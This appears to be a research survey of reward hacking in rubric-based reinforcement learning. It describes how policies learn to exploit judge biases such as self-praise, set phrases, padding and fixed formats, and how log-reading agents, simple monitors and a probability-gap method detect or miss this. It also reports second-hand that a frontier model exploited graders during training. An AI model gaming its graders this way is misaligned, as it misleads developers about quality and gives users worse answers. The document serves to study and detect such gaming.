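Here b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not. The clean score runs from 0 to 1 and α is 0.5 in the main runs, so a mediocre response with a clean score of 0.6 gets 1.1 if it has the feature, more than a perfect response without it. The researchers train the policy on the total but record both parts.

They planted four biases, one at a time:

- **Set words**, such as variants of "empower" on one dataset and the closing phrase "feel free" on the other
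- **Format**, a fixed structure in three parts
- **Tone**, which favours blessing phrases
- **Self-praise**, which favours statements that the response is good

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. There were eight runs in total across two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct.

The researchers dated the start of gaming to the first step at which the average bonus reached a set threshold and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the highest-scoring responses. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often. The bonus threshold ranged from 0.08 to 0.12, equivalent to 16 to 24 per cent of responses earning the bonus, and the minimum share ranged from 15 to 30 per cent.

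| Dataset | Planted bias | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Set words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | never | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Set words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | never | – |

In the six runs with gaming, the total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. A flaw in a judge can therefore go unexploited for a whole training run but still be exploited in a longer one.

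### Why some biases take longer to find

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often a feature already appears in good responses. They looked at responses from the first 60 steps, before any gaming had begun, and counted a response as good if its clean score was above 0.5. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a good response has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one does.

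Suppose 6 of 50 good responses contain self-praise, as do 10 of 50 poor ones. The odds of self-praise are 6/44, or 0.136, for the good responses and 10/40, or 0.25, for the poor ones. The odds ratio is about 0.55, close to the real values for self-praise. The clean score then discourages self-praise, which can spread only if the bonus outweighs this effect. If 10 of the 50 good responses also contained self-praise, the odds ratio would be 1 and the clean score would not discourage it.

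Within each dataset, biases with higher ratios were found sooner. But the highest ratios are barely above 1, so the features that spread early had almost no link to good answers. The result is clearer for self-praise, which was associated with poor answers and took a long time to spread.

The pattern is also weaker than the researchers suggest. They repeated two of the runs with other bonuses and concluded that the pattern held each time. With a bonus of 0.3, however, set words on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than format on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), yet gaming began earlier, at step 133 rather than 316. The order was also wrong with a bonus of 1.0. Differences between the datasets or the difficulty of producing the format may explain this. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is, which the researchers themselves give as the reason two runs showed no gaming.

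Chance may also explain some of the differences, because each setting had only one run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured how much the start of gaming varies between repeated runs, using 325 runs on programming tasks. It defined the start as the first step at which at least half the responses cheated. Predicting the median start of five runs from the median of five others with the same settings gave an average error of 24 per cent. A gap like the one between steps 68 and 91 could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 68 and 460 is far too large for that.

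Once a policy has found a bias, the behaviour that exploits it can spread very fast. On HealthBench, the share of responses with the set words rose from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps, so a developer who checked every 25 steps could miss the whole rise. The three-part format on VerInstruct spread more slowly, taking 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference.

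The researchers think the format spread slowly because it was hard to produce. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66 per cent of attempts and each of the other three features in 95 to 100 per cent. Their explanation is plausible, but the format is the only difficult feature they tested.

### How much damage the planted biases did

The researchers then tested the trained policies on ordinary benchmarks. IFBench measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

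| Reward used in training | Trained on HealthBench: HealthBench | Trained on HealthBench: Arena-Hard | Trained on VerInstruct: IFBench | Trained on VerInstruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 42.8 | 10.3 | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 | 10.6 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Set words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | – | – |
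| Format | – | – | 27.3 | 7.0 |

Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most harm. On HealthBench, the resulting policy scored 11.3 points below the one trained without a planted bias, and well below the initial model. A long period without visible gaming therefore does not show that a run is safe.

Periodically checking a general benchmark would not always have revealed the gaming. The self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct had the worst IFBench score but the best Arena-Hard score. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge model may favor some of the same habits that the biased judge rewarded.

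### An agent that reads the training logs

The same researchers built an agent to work out from the logs when gaming began. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards from each step, but not the clean scores or bonuses. It can read samples, run statistical checks and write Python code. It typically compares early responses with late ones, guesses what has changed, then counts how often the suspected behavior occurs at different steps to narrow down when it started rising sharply.

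The table compares it with two alternatives that use the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus. One is a general coding agent (Claude Code) with access to the same logs. The other is a simple monitor that reads three responses, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. The reference range covers the answers from all twelve threshold combinations.

| Run | Reference range | Log-reading agent | Coding agent | Simple monitor |
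|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, set words | 115–161 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301–443 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68–79 | 75 | 91 | no alert |
| HealthBench, set words | 91–95 | 86 | 96 | no alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | 474 | no alert |

The agent's estimate fell within the range in four runs and missed it by five or six steps in the other two. It differed from the most common reference step by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the gradual format run. The agent cost about five cents per run.

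The monitor's failures show why it matters to compare responses from different points in training. A closing line such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in a single response, and becomes suspicious only when it was rare at step 50 and is very common at step 150. Showing the monitor the rewards did not help.

These results show that the agent can identify when gaming began after the fact, which is easier than detecting it as it starts. The agent had the complete log, including late steps where the gaming was obvious. In one exploratory trial, an agent running on a different model compared only the first and last steps and placed the start at step 631 instead of 116. During live training, an agent would have no later steps to use for comparison.

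The researchers also tested the agent only on the six runs with gaming. They did not measure false alarms on the two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias, or on the runs with no planted bias. Training changes responses even without gaming, so a developer would need to know how often the agent mistakes improvement for gaming.

The agent can also correctly identify when gaming began but misdescribe the behaviour. When powered by a different Qwen model, it dated the start of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described the habit as a format template. The date would be accurate enough for choosing a checkpoint to return to, but a developer who used the description to write a new criterion would penalise the wrong thing.

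### Why natural biases may be harder to spot

A planted bias attaches a large reward to a single, consistent habit, which a text search can often find. The natural errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, such as giving credit when a response meets only half of a compound criterion, leave no shared phrase for an agent to count. To find such an error, the agent would have to compare each response closely with its rubric, which is the task the judge got wrong.

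Research on other kinds of gaming suggests the same. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models are much worse at detecting cheating in code when it depends on meaning than when it shows in the syntax. In *RH-Detect* (2026), Quan, Opryshko and colleagues asked six models to identify gaming in individual transcripts. The four strongest models with complete results were right 91 to 95 per cent of the time on style gaming, such as filling a recommendation letter with superlatives because the score counts positive words. Their overall accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower on two datasets of long tasks with tools than on the other sources.

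Planted faults can be hard to find, however. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built a test from records of AI agents doing machine-learning research. Natural cheating was rare and came in few varieties, so they inserted examples of cheating into 128 of the 169 records. The best model reached an F1 score of only 65 per cent at locating the offending commands. A typical record had over a million characters and one such command, whereas a policy that games a rubric repeats the same behaviour across thousands of responses. That repetition makes the gaming easier for the log-reading agent to detect, provided the behaviour has a recognisable form.

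CHERRL's reference dates cover only the planted bias, but a policy can also exploit the natural biases of the "clean" judge, which is an ordinary language model without an added bonus. In the HealthBench run with self-praise, a coding agent using Claude Haiku reported growing response length at step 158, about 300 steps before the reference date. CHERRL counts this report as an error, but the agent may have noticed real padding unrelated to the planted bias.

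### Comparing the policy with itself

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls the second method the self-internalization gap. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. If training has taught the policy to satisfy the criteria, it should assign them a high probability even without the rubric. This method doesn't require a judge or a guess about what gaming looks like.

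For a response o, let ℓ be the average log-probability per token. The gap is the average, over all prompts and responses, of

Δ = ℓ(o | prompt) − ℓ(o | prompt and rubric)

The gap is normally negative, and it rises towards zero as the token probabilities with and without the rubric get closer. Suppose a response is three tokens long and the rubric affects only the first, "Call", raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The gap is (ln 0.2 − ln 0.8) / 3, or −0.46. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.6 and leaves the probability with the rubric at 0.8, the gap rises to −0.10.

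The researchers calculated the gap at regular checkpoints, using ten responses to each of 300 prompts. Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two measures that improve steadily early in training will correlate strongly, even if they diverge later.

The timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training and then levelled off or widened again. With the strong judge, it kept narrowing until the last checkpoint. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

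The method also worked for larger policies (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) trained with the weak judge in medicine. Stopping at the gap's best point would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13 points below its peak, while stopping at the highest training reward would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below. The benefit is small because the panel's reward declined only slowly after its peak.

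The gap could also close because the responses written with the rubric got worse. In both weak-judge runs, however, the policy with the rubric in view earned a similar share of the panel's reward throughout training, 75 to 83 per cent in medicine and 65 to 69 per cent in science, so these responses did not get worse. Response length does not explain the results either. Medical responses grew 4.1 times longer with the weak judge and 2.8 times longer with the strong one, yet the gap closed further with the strong judge.

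The method probably works because a trick that fools only the judge does not make rubric-guided responses more likely. It requires access to the policy's token probabilities, which a developer training a model has, and about 3,000 new responses per check at the researchers' settings. It does not show which criteria the policy is gaming. A developer can recognise a peak only after the gap has stopped improving, so they need to keep earlier checkpoints and go back to one of them.

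*RELAY* automates a similar decision about when to stop using a teacher's guidance. It compares the average difference between teacher and student over the latest 20 steps with the average over the previous 20, and drops the teacher when the improvement stays below 5 per cent for five comparisons in a row. This happened between steps 122 and 171 in four different runs with the same settings. Training on the rubric reward continues after the teacher is dropped.

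*RELAY* also suggests that a smaller gap does not prove that answers are better. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the teacher, its score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 48.6 to 56.1, but its HealthBench score fell from 33.8 to 29.2. A developer who trains on this gap can no longer use it as an independent check.

The gap's main weakness is that it uses the rubric as the standard. If the criteria reward padding, the policy will pad its responses when given them, and learning to pad without them will close the gap. This is consistent with the strong-judge run in medicine, where the gap kept closing although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. GPT-5.4 also compared responses without a rubric at intervals during training. In all four runs, the trained policy eventually lost more than half of the comparisons on accuracy, conciseness, relevance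 and safety, while still winning on completeness. Repeating such comparisons during training would reveal faults in the criteria that neither the training reward nor the gap can show.

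## Whether the damage depends on the task and on who measures it

Most evidence of harm comes from medicine, where a long answer can make the most important instruction easy to miss. Extra material may do less harm in a literature review, where readers often want breadth, or in a story. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared domains by training separate Qwen3-4B policies on medicine, science, general dialogue and writing.

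The physicians' criteria apply only to medicine, so the researchers used four general ones. A response should address the main request before anything extra, adapt to the user's situation, include only material that helps, and separate well-supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded responses to 200 prompts in each domain on these criteria, and the appropriateness score is the average share met. The changes below are averages over three training runs.

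| Domain | Untrained model | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The weighted sum did by far the most damage in medicine, where every run lost at least 26.5 points. On this measure, it did no detectable damage in writing, and every writing run gained at least 13.9 points.

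### Hollow naming and unrequested substance

The researchers attribute these differences to what each domain's rubrics reward. They repeated two edits from their medical test on 300 of the untrained model's answers in each domain. One edit named an item, and the other added correct material that no criterion required.

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for added substance | Naming as a share of substance |
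|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 7% |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −8% |

In medicine, a policy can raise its reward either by naming something or by adding real content. Many medical criteria require a mention, so a bare name raises the reward about a third as much as a real addition. In writing and science, the effects of naming are too small to distinguish from zero. A typical science criterion requires a derivation, and 195 of the 300 naming edits in science left the reward unchanged, compared with 37 in medicine. A science policy therefore has to write something substantial to raise its reward, but even a correct derivation makes the answer harder to use if the user did not ask for it.

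This account fits medicine better than the other domains. Both edits earned more in dialogue than in science, yet appropriateness fell more in every science run than in any dialogue run. Writing fits the account even less well. Adding substance earned 18.9 points there and lowered the share of answers that passed the criterion against unhelpful material by 37.5 points, the largest drop in any domain, so training should have made writing worse.

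The researchers say the gain in writing remains unexplained. They suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but the reward hardly depends on where the material goes. In medicine, for example, the reward rose by 41.4 points when they appended the material and by 40.3 when they worked it in. Few answers allowed a fair comparison, and the test did not examine what trained writing policies do. The untrained model also had its lowest score in writing, so it may have had more to gain from longer, fuller responses.

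The domains differ in their rubrics as well as their tasks. Science rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, with graded weights and some penalties, while the other domains have 27 to 32 criteria with positive weights. With only four domains, the researchers cannot tell whether the task or the form of the rubric matters more.

The best remedy also varies by task. In dialogue, letting the judge score the whole rubric at once recovered 5.1 to 5.9 points, close to the 6.8 from ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria. In science, scoring the whole rubric at once recovered 0.5 to 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Grouping the science criteria without rewording them recovered 2.6 points, and rewriting each one separately gained only about 2, so science seems to need both changes.

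ProRubric does less well when users want breadth. On ResearchQA, the benchmark of scholarly questions, it scored 61.1, against 62.9 for the weighted sum. Its answers tended to summarise the main research methods and sometimes left out niche ones, so someone planning a literature review might prefer the longer list.

The damage is sometimes worse in science than in medicine. In *Rubric Dropout*, the reference score fell much further in science, perhaps because the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, makes more mistakes there.

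### Writing, where judges prefer models to experts

The measured gain in writing is only as reliable as the judge. Li and colleagues, at Meta, tested judges by removing a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from good computer-science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each wrote replacements of about the original length. Both models then judged which version was better, without a rubric and with the versions shown in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used rubrics generated from instructions that GPT-5.6 had written, the replacement scored higher every time.

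The researchers assumed that the experts' sections were better than the replacements and did not have people compare them. But the rubrics were flawed. They listed the claims, methods and results from the paper that a section should convey, so they favoured sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised experts for leaving things out on purpose. *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025) gives another reason to doubt model judges. It found that capable reasoning models could not reliably identify "slop", or low-quality AI writing, and that standard automatic measures of relevance, coherence and fluency failed to capture human annotators' preferences.

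Li and colleagues' remedy uses expert writing to improve the rubrics. One model writes rubrics from a set of instructions, and another revises the instructions whenever the rubrics score a model's text above the expert's. The researchers ran seven rounds on eight papers and tested the results on five others. On those five, the model's sections at first scored 4.2 points above the experts', but in the best round the experts' sections scored 2.8 points higher. The experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so most of the change came from lower scores for the model. The new rubrics reward careful selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

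Rubrics chosen to separate human writing from model writing could end up measuring who wrote a text instead of how good it is. The researchers told the revising model to avoid superficial signs, and then compared GPT-5.6 with human papers of different quality. The best papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37. There is no obvious reason why rubrics that measured only authorship would produce this order. But even the weakest papers beat GPT-5.6, so the rubrics may still partly measure authorship.

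The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the learned rubrics with GRPO and used GPT-5.6 to evaluate it, with the human score set at 10. After one round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on. On a second set, it scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before training. Some of that drop occurred because the researchers designed the second set to expose the new policy's remaining faults. After training on both sets, the policy scored 9.6 on a third set that it had not trained on, up from 8.4 for the initial model. This gain is encouraging, but all three sets came from the same procedure.

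Training on stories changed the style in a way the rubric score did not reflect. The score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above every frontier model tested, but the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. The researchers then added a program that rewarded the policy for matching human writing on statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. The average sentence fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

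The method improved Wikipedia articles less, raising their score only from 2.7 to 4.0. GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues think the training judge was too weak for this task.

Length can also affect the comparison between people and models. In early tests without a word limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores. In the main experiments, models were asked to stay within about 15 per cent of the original length, so padding does not explain why the judges preferred their sections.

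### Fixed writing rubrics and sameness

A fixed rubric can also make a model's writing less varied. *Rubric Curriculum RL* measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write stories with a fixed rubric, its entropy fell to 73 per cent of its initial value. The stories repeated more phrases, and a few contained stray text in other languages.

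The researchers' own method adds one criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on each criterion. With this method, entropy stayed at 93 per cent of its initial value. The researchers chose the 100-step interval after training policies on single criteria, such as plot coherence. Each policy kept improving on its criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

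On FictionBench, a set of story prompts, GPT-5.2 preferred the new method's stories to the untrained model's 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for the fixed rubric. The rate was 69.6 per cent when the method compared stories in pairs but did not introduce criteria gradually, so most of the improvement over the fixed rubric on this benchmark came from the pairwise comparisons.

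These results make the writing gain in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* look less general. That study also trained Qwen3-4B, and its judges preferred the trained policy in nearly every decided pair. On another story benchmark in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the fixed-rubric policy beat the untrained model only 51.7 to 61.1 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The first study used a separate rubric for each prompt, while the second used one general rubric for all stories, which may explain some of the difference.

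### When reference judges disagree

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had two models judge pairs of responses without a rubric. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, excluding ties.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
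|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judges agree on the direction everywhere except in science, where they favour opposite models on the same 300 pairs. DeepSeek preferred the trained model in 262 pairs and the untrained one in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model in 15 and the untrained one in 151, and rated the other 134 as ties. Because of those ties, the figure of 90.3 per cent overstates GPT-5.6-luna's preference.

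The judges seem to differ mainly in how much weight they give to completeness. DeepSeek did detect the padding, since it passed at most 1 per cent of the trained model's answers to the same science questions on the criterion against unhelpful material, compared with 35 to 42 per cent of the untrained model's. But the trained model's answers also covered more of what scholars expect, and DeepSeek counted this for more than the extra length.

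The measured damage in science therefore depends on how the researchers put the question. DeepSeek scored the model lower on appropriateness after training, but overwhelmingly preferred the trained model in a pairwise comparison. On the prompts used for that comparison, almost all of the fall in appropriateness came from two of the four criteria, avoiding unhelpful material and adapting to the user. The trained answers were slightly better at dealing with the main request. Completeness could make up for padding in an overall comparison, but not when DeepSeek scored the criteria separately.

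The same conflict is smaller in dialogue. Both judges preferred the trained policy, although its appropriateness fell, mostly because it did worse on the criterion against unhelpful material.

Judges also disagree about whether the remedy, ProRubric, produces a better model than no rubric training. In medicine, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric policy in 80.2 per cent of decided pairs, while DeepSeek did so in 33.1 per cent.

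The ranking of several methods changes less from judge to judge than the size of any one effect. GPT-5.6-luna also scored eleven medical models on the physicians' criteria. It gave the untrained model 33.7 where DeepSeek gave 54.1, but the two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.84. Under a third judge, from the same family as the training judge, weighted-sum training lowered the score by only 8.2 points, compared with 28.1 under DeepSeek. The training did harm in medicine according to all three judges' scores, but the amount varies.

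### How closely the judges match people

The researchers checked DeepSeek against about 61,000 verdicts by physicians on whether responses met HealthBench's consensus criteria. DeepSeek agreed with individual physicians at a balanced F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.65 between physicians and the 0.71 OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek did worst on the theme of complex responses, with 0.45 compared with the physicians' 0.57. Rubric training tends to produce long, detailed answers, so this weakness could affect the main results.

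The reference panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also agreed with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. Both checks compared verdicts on single criteria. A judge could agree with doctors on every criterion and still disagree with them about whether a complete answer is worth reading three times as much text. When judging without a rubric, the panel preferred the untrained medical model. That finding depends on the panel's overall judgement, which the criterion-level check does not validate.

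### What human readers preferred

Of the few studies that have asked people to compare trained models' outputs, *Rubric Curriculum RL* has the largest sample. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order and preferred the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time. All three agreed on 70.8 per cent of comparisons. This is good evidence that training with changing criteria can improve fiction for human readers. But the annotators did not read stories from the fixed-rubric policy, so the evidence that a fixed rubric does worse still comes from model judges.

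Li and colleagues' human evidence is much more limited. In blind comparisons with the initial model, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections of their own papers by 16 to 2 and its stories by 19 to 1. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, based his public claim to have "solved the AI slop problem" on these 38 judgements. Results this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance, but the judges had developed the method and knew the kinds of fault it was meant to remove.

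The researchers also did not compare the trained model's text with the experts' originals or with text from a model trained on ordinary rubrics. The 38 judgements therefore support the training procedure as a whole, but they do not show that aligning the rubrics with expert writing caused the improvement.

The blind comparison of GEAR covered only how well responses fit the rubric. The model judges disagree on how a model trained on a weighted sum compares with an untrained one, and none of these studies had doctors or scientists make that comparison.

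### What a decisive human study would need

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, tested whether its rubrics covered the criticisms that experts would make. After writing the rubrics, its researchers gave each scientist three follow-ups to a paper that scientist had published. Each follow-up was written by a different AI system, and they were presented in random order without the systems' names. Of the scientists' 247 criticisms, only 41 concerned whether a paper followed the requested direction, which the rubrics were meant to measure. Another 133 were major weaknesses that a reviewer would raise.

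A study of rubric training could apply this design to medicine and science. For each prompt, outside experts would compare answers from the untrained model, a policy trained on the weighted sum of the rubric's criteria, and a policy trained on the same criteria combined differently. The experts would first choose the best answer without a rubric, then mark factual errors, and only then apply the criteria. Comparing their judgments with the training judge's verdicts would separate the judge's mistakes from faults in the criteria or in how they are combined.

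The answers should not reveal which system wrote them, and removing names is not enough if one policy's answers contain self-praise or repeat the wording of a rubric. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the instructions for writing research plans forbid self-praise and, when they include a rubric, direct mention of its items. A human study could do the same, but it would also have to report how often the unedited answers contained self-praise or rubric wording, because users would see it.

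The judges seem to disagree because of length, so experts could compare the answers at their natural length and again under a shared limit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with DeepSeek as the judge. With both policies limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek preferred ProRubric to the weighted sum in 83 per cent of decided medical pairs and 79 per cent of decided science pairs. The same test with experts would show whether they object to the answers' length or to their content.

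The sample would not have to be enormous. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true preference of 60 to 40, using the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)² / 0.1² ≈ 194

decided pairs. If experts tied as often as GPT-5.6-luna did in science, that would mean about 350 pairs per comparison. The pairs should come from several training runs, because DeepSeek's preference for the untrained medical model had a standard deviation of 13 points across three runs.

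For medical advice, the study should also test ordinary readers. One group could read the untrained model's answer about the father's chest pain and another the trained model's, with the same short time limit, and then say what they would do first. The difference between the groups in the share who would call an ambulance would measure the harm from buried advice, and no judge would have to decide how much completeness is worth.

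## Whether stronger models and judges reduce the gaming

Many of the experiments so far paired a policy of 8 billion parameters or fewer with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge from 2024. Companies that sell language models train much larger policies and can pay for better judges. Better judges might reduce gaming because they leave fewer loopholes, and a strong training judge did reduce both wrong credits and the loss of quality. But gaming might also get worse, because more capable policies can exploit loopholes that small ones cannot. For instance, one planted format seems to have spread slowly because a 4-billion-parameter policy often failed to produce it.

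### Larger policies

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared medical policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained with the weak judge. At the first check, the reference panel rejected about 39 per cent of the newly gained credits at every size. By the end of training, this exploitation rate had risen by about 25 percentage points at every size, although the two larger policies trained for slightly fewer steps.

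*Rubric Dropout* trained three smaller policies with the same weak judge, and its results seem to show that size does help. The table covers its runs without dropout and gives averages over steps 400 to 600. "Wrong" is the share of all criteria that the training judge credited but the reference judge rejected. "Fall" is the drop in the reference score from its peak, in points.

| Policy size | Medicine: wrong | Medicine: reference score | Medicine: fall | Science: wrong | Science: reference score | Science: fall |
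|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 57.6% | 16.3% | 3.5 | 48.3% | 34.4% | 15.9 |
| 4 billion | 47.1% | 23.2% | 4.7 | 46.7% | 41.6% | 21.6 |
| 8 billion | 40.4% | 28.2% | 3.0 | 37.3% | 50.4% | 17.1 |

The two studies measure different things. *Rubric Dropout* counts wrong credits as a share of all criteria, and a policy that meets more criteria leaves fewer for the judge to credit wrongly. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies with 87.7 per cent of the medical criteria, but the reference judge put the true shares at 43.4 and 48.7 per cent. The exploitation rate covers only newly gained credits, which become less reliable as a policy of any size runs out of criteria it can meet.

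The results are therefore compatible. In the comparison of larger policies, the training judge gave all three sizes similar final scores, while the panel scored the larger ones higher, so the total undeserved reward must have fallen with size there too. Larger policies deserved more of the reward they received, but the credits they added late in training were just as unreliable.

Using a larger policy also did not prevent the late decline in quality. In *Rubric Dropout*, the 4-billion-parameter policy fell furthest from its peak in both subjects, and in science the largest policy fell slightly further than the smallest. Nearly all these results come from single runs, so the ranking of sizes could be due to chance. All the runs used the same weak judge, so they can't show whether a large policy would game a strong judge.

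### Better judges

Newer and larger judges usually make fewer mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested candidate judges on science responses. GPT-5-nano wrongly gave credit in 13.0 per cent of verdicts, GPT-5-mini in 8.4 per cent and GPT-5 in 4.1 per cent. But size is an unreliable guide across model families. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit in 31.0 per cent of verdicts, compared with 5.7 per cent for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

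A developer can also train a judge instead of using a larger one. Yu and colleagues had several frontier models grade the same responses, took the median score for each criterion, and trained their judge to reproduce it. The median removes mistakes that only one model makes, but a policy could still learn to exploit the mistakes that most of them share.

Another option is to let the policy's own model do the judging, so that larger policies automatically get better judges. This only works if a model is better at recognising good responses than at writing them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* measured the difference on stories as

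gap = V(N) − G

where G is the average quality of a single story and V(N) is the average quality of the story that the model picks from N of its own. GPT-5.2 served as the measure of quality. The gap was positive for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, grew with N, and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model at every N. This suggests that self-judging becomes more useful as models grow, but two sizes are thin evidence, and choosing among a few stories is an easier test for a judge than training.

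### Frontier models and a hidden rubric

Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, tested how well frontier models can work out a rubric they never see. The researchers work at Fulcrum Research, which studies AI agents. In their task, an agent writes instructions for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses them to write poems. Claude Opus 4.6 then scores each poem against a hidden rubric modelled on a poet's style. The agent has a fixed budget of scores. At the end it submits its best instructions, and the researchers test them on new topics. They report the result as

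normalised score = (S − S_blind) / (S_visible − S_blind)

where S is the average score with the agent's instructions, S_blind the average with no guidance, and S_visible the average with the rubric in view. A score of 0 means that the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means that its instructions worked as well as the rubric itself.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 had to satisfy a rubric based on Milton. It began by asking for the work of a skilled poet, which scored 3.3. Free verse scored 3.0 and a high Romantic style scored 4.1. The agent then looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, added them to the instructions one at a time, and tested removing some of them. Its final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics, a normalised score of 0.91. It used 478 of its 1,000 scores, far fewer than even a small GRPO run needs.

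More capable models did not always do better. Fable 5 led when scores were scarce but stopped improving at the largest budget, where it finished about level with Opus 4.6. All the agents tended to leave part of their budget unused.

The experiment shows that a capable model can infer much of a hidden rubric from its scores, and additive scoring with partial credit makes this easier. But the experiment does not measure gaming, because satisfying the rubric was the agent's whole task and the researchers had no separate measure of whether the poems improved. They also did not train a model. Under GRPO, a policy never sees its scores, so it cannot test the rubric this way. It could still guess in its reasoning what a grader rewards, and training would reinforce the guesses that raised its score.

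Some second-hand evidence suggests that frontier models reason about graders during training. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, summarises Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5. It reports that the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding environments where cheating was a high risk, and actively exploited the grader in a smaller share. These figures concern graders for code, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would game a medical rubric.

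### What developers disclose about training

The Chinese company Moonshot used rubrics to reward its model K2 on tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the largest policy in the size comparisons. It writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as the critic and compares them in pairs against three sets of criteria. One set expresses the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have, another is meant to prevent reward hacking, and staff write the third for particular contexts. Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory, but the critic decides how much the others matter, which is closer to holistic aggregation than to a weighted sum.

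Moonshot also keeps updating the critic during training, using responses to tasks with checkable answers, and expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. This seems more likely to help with factual mistakes than with padding, because the known answer to a mathematics problem doesn't indicate how much text a reader wants.

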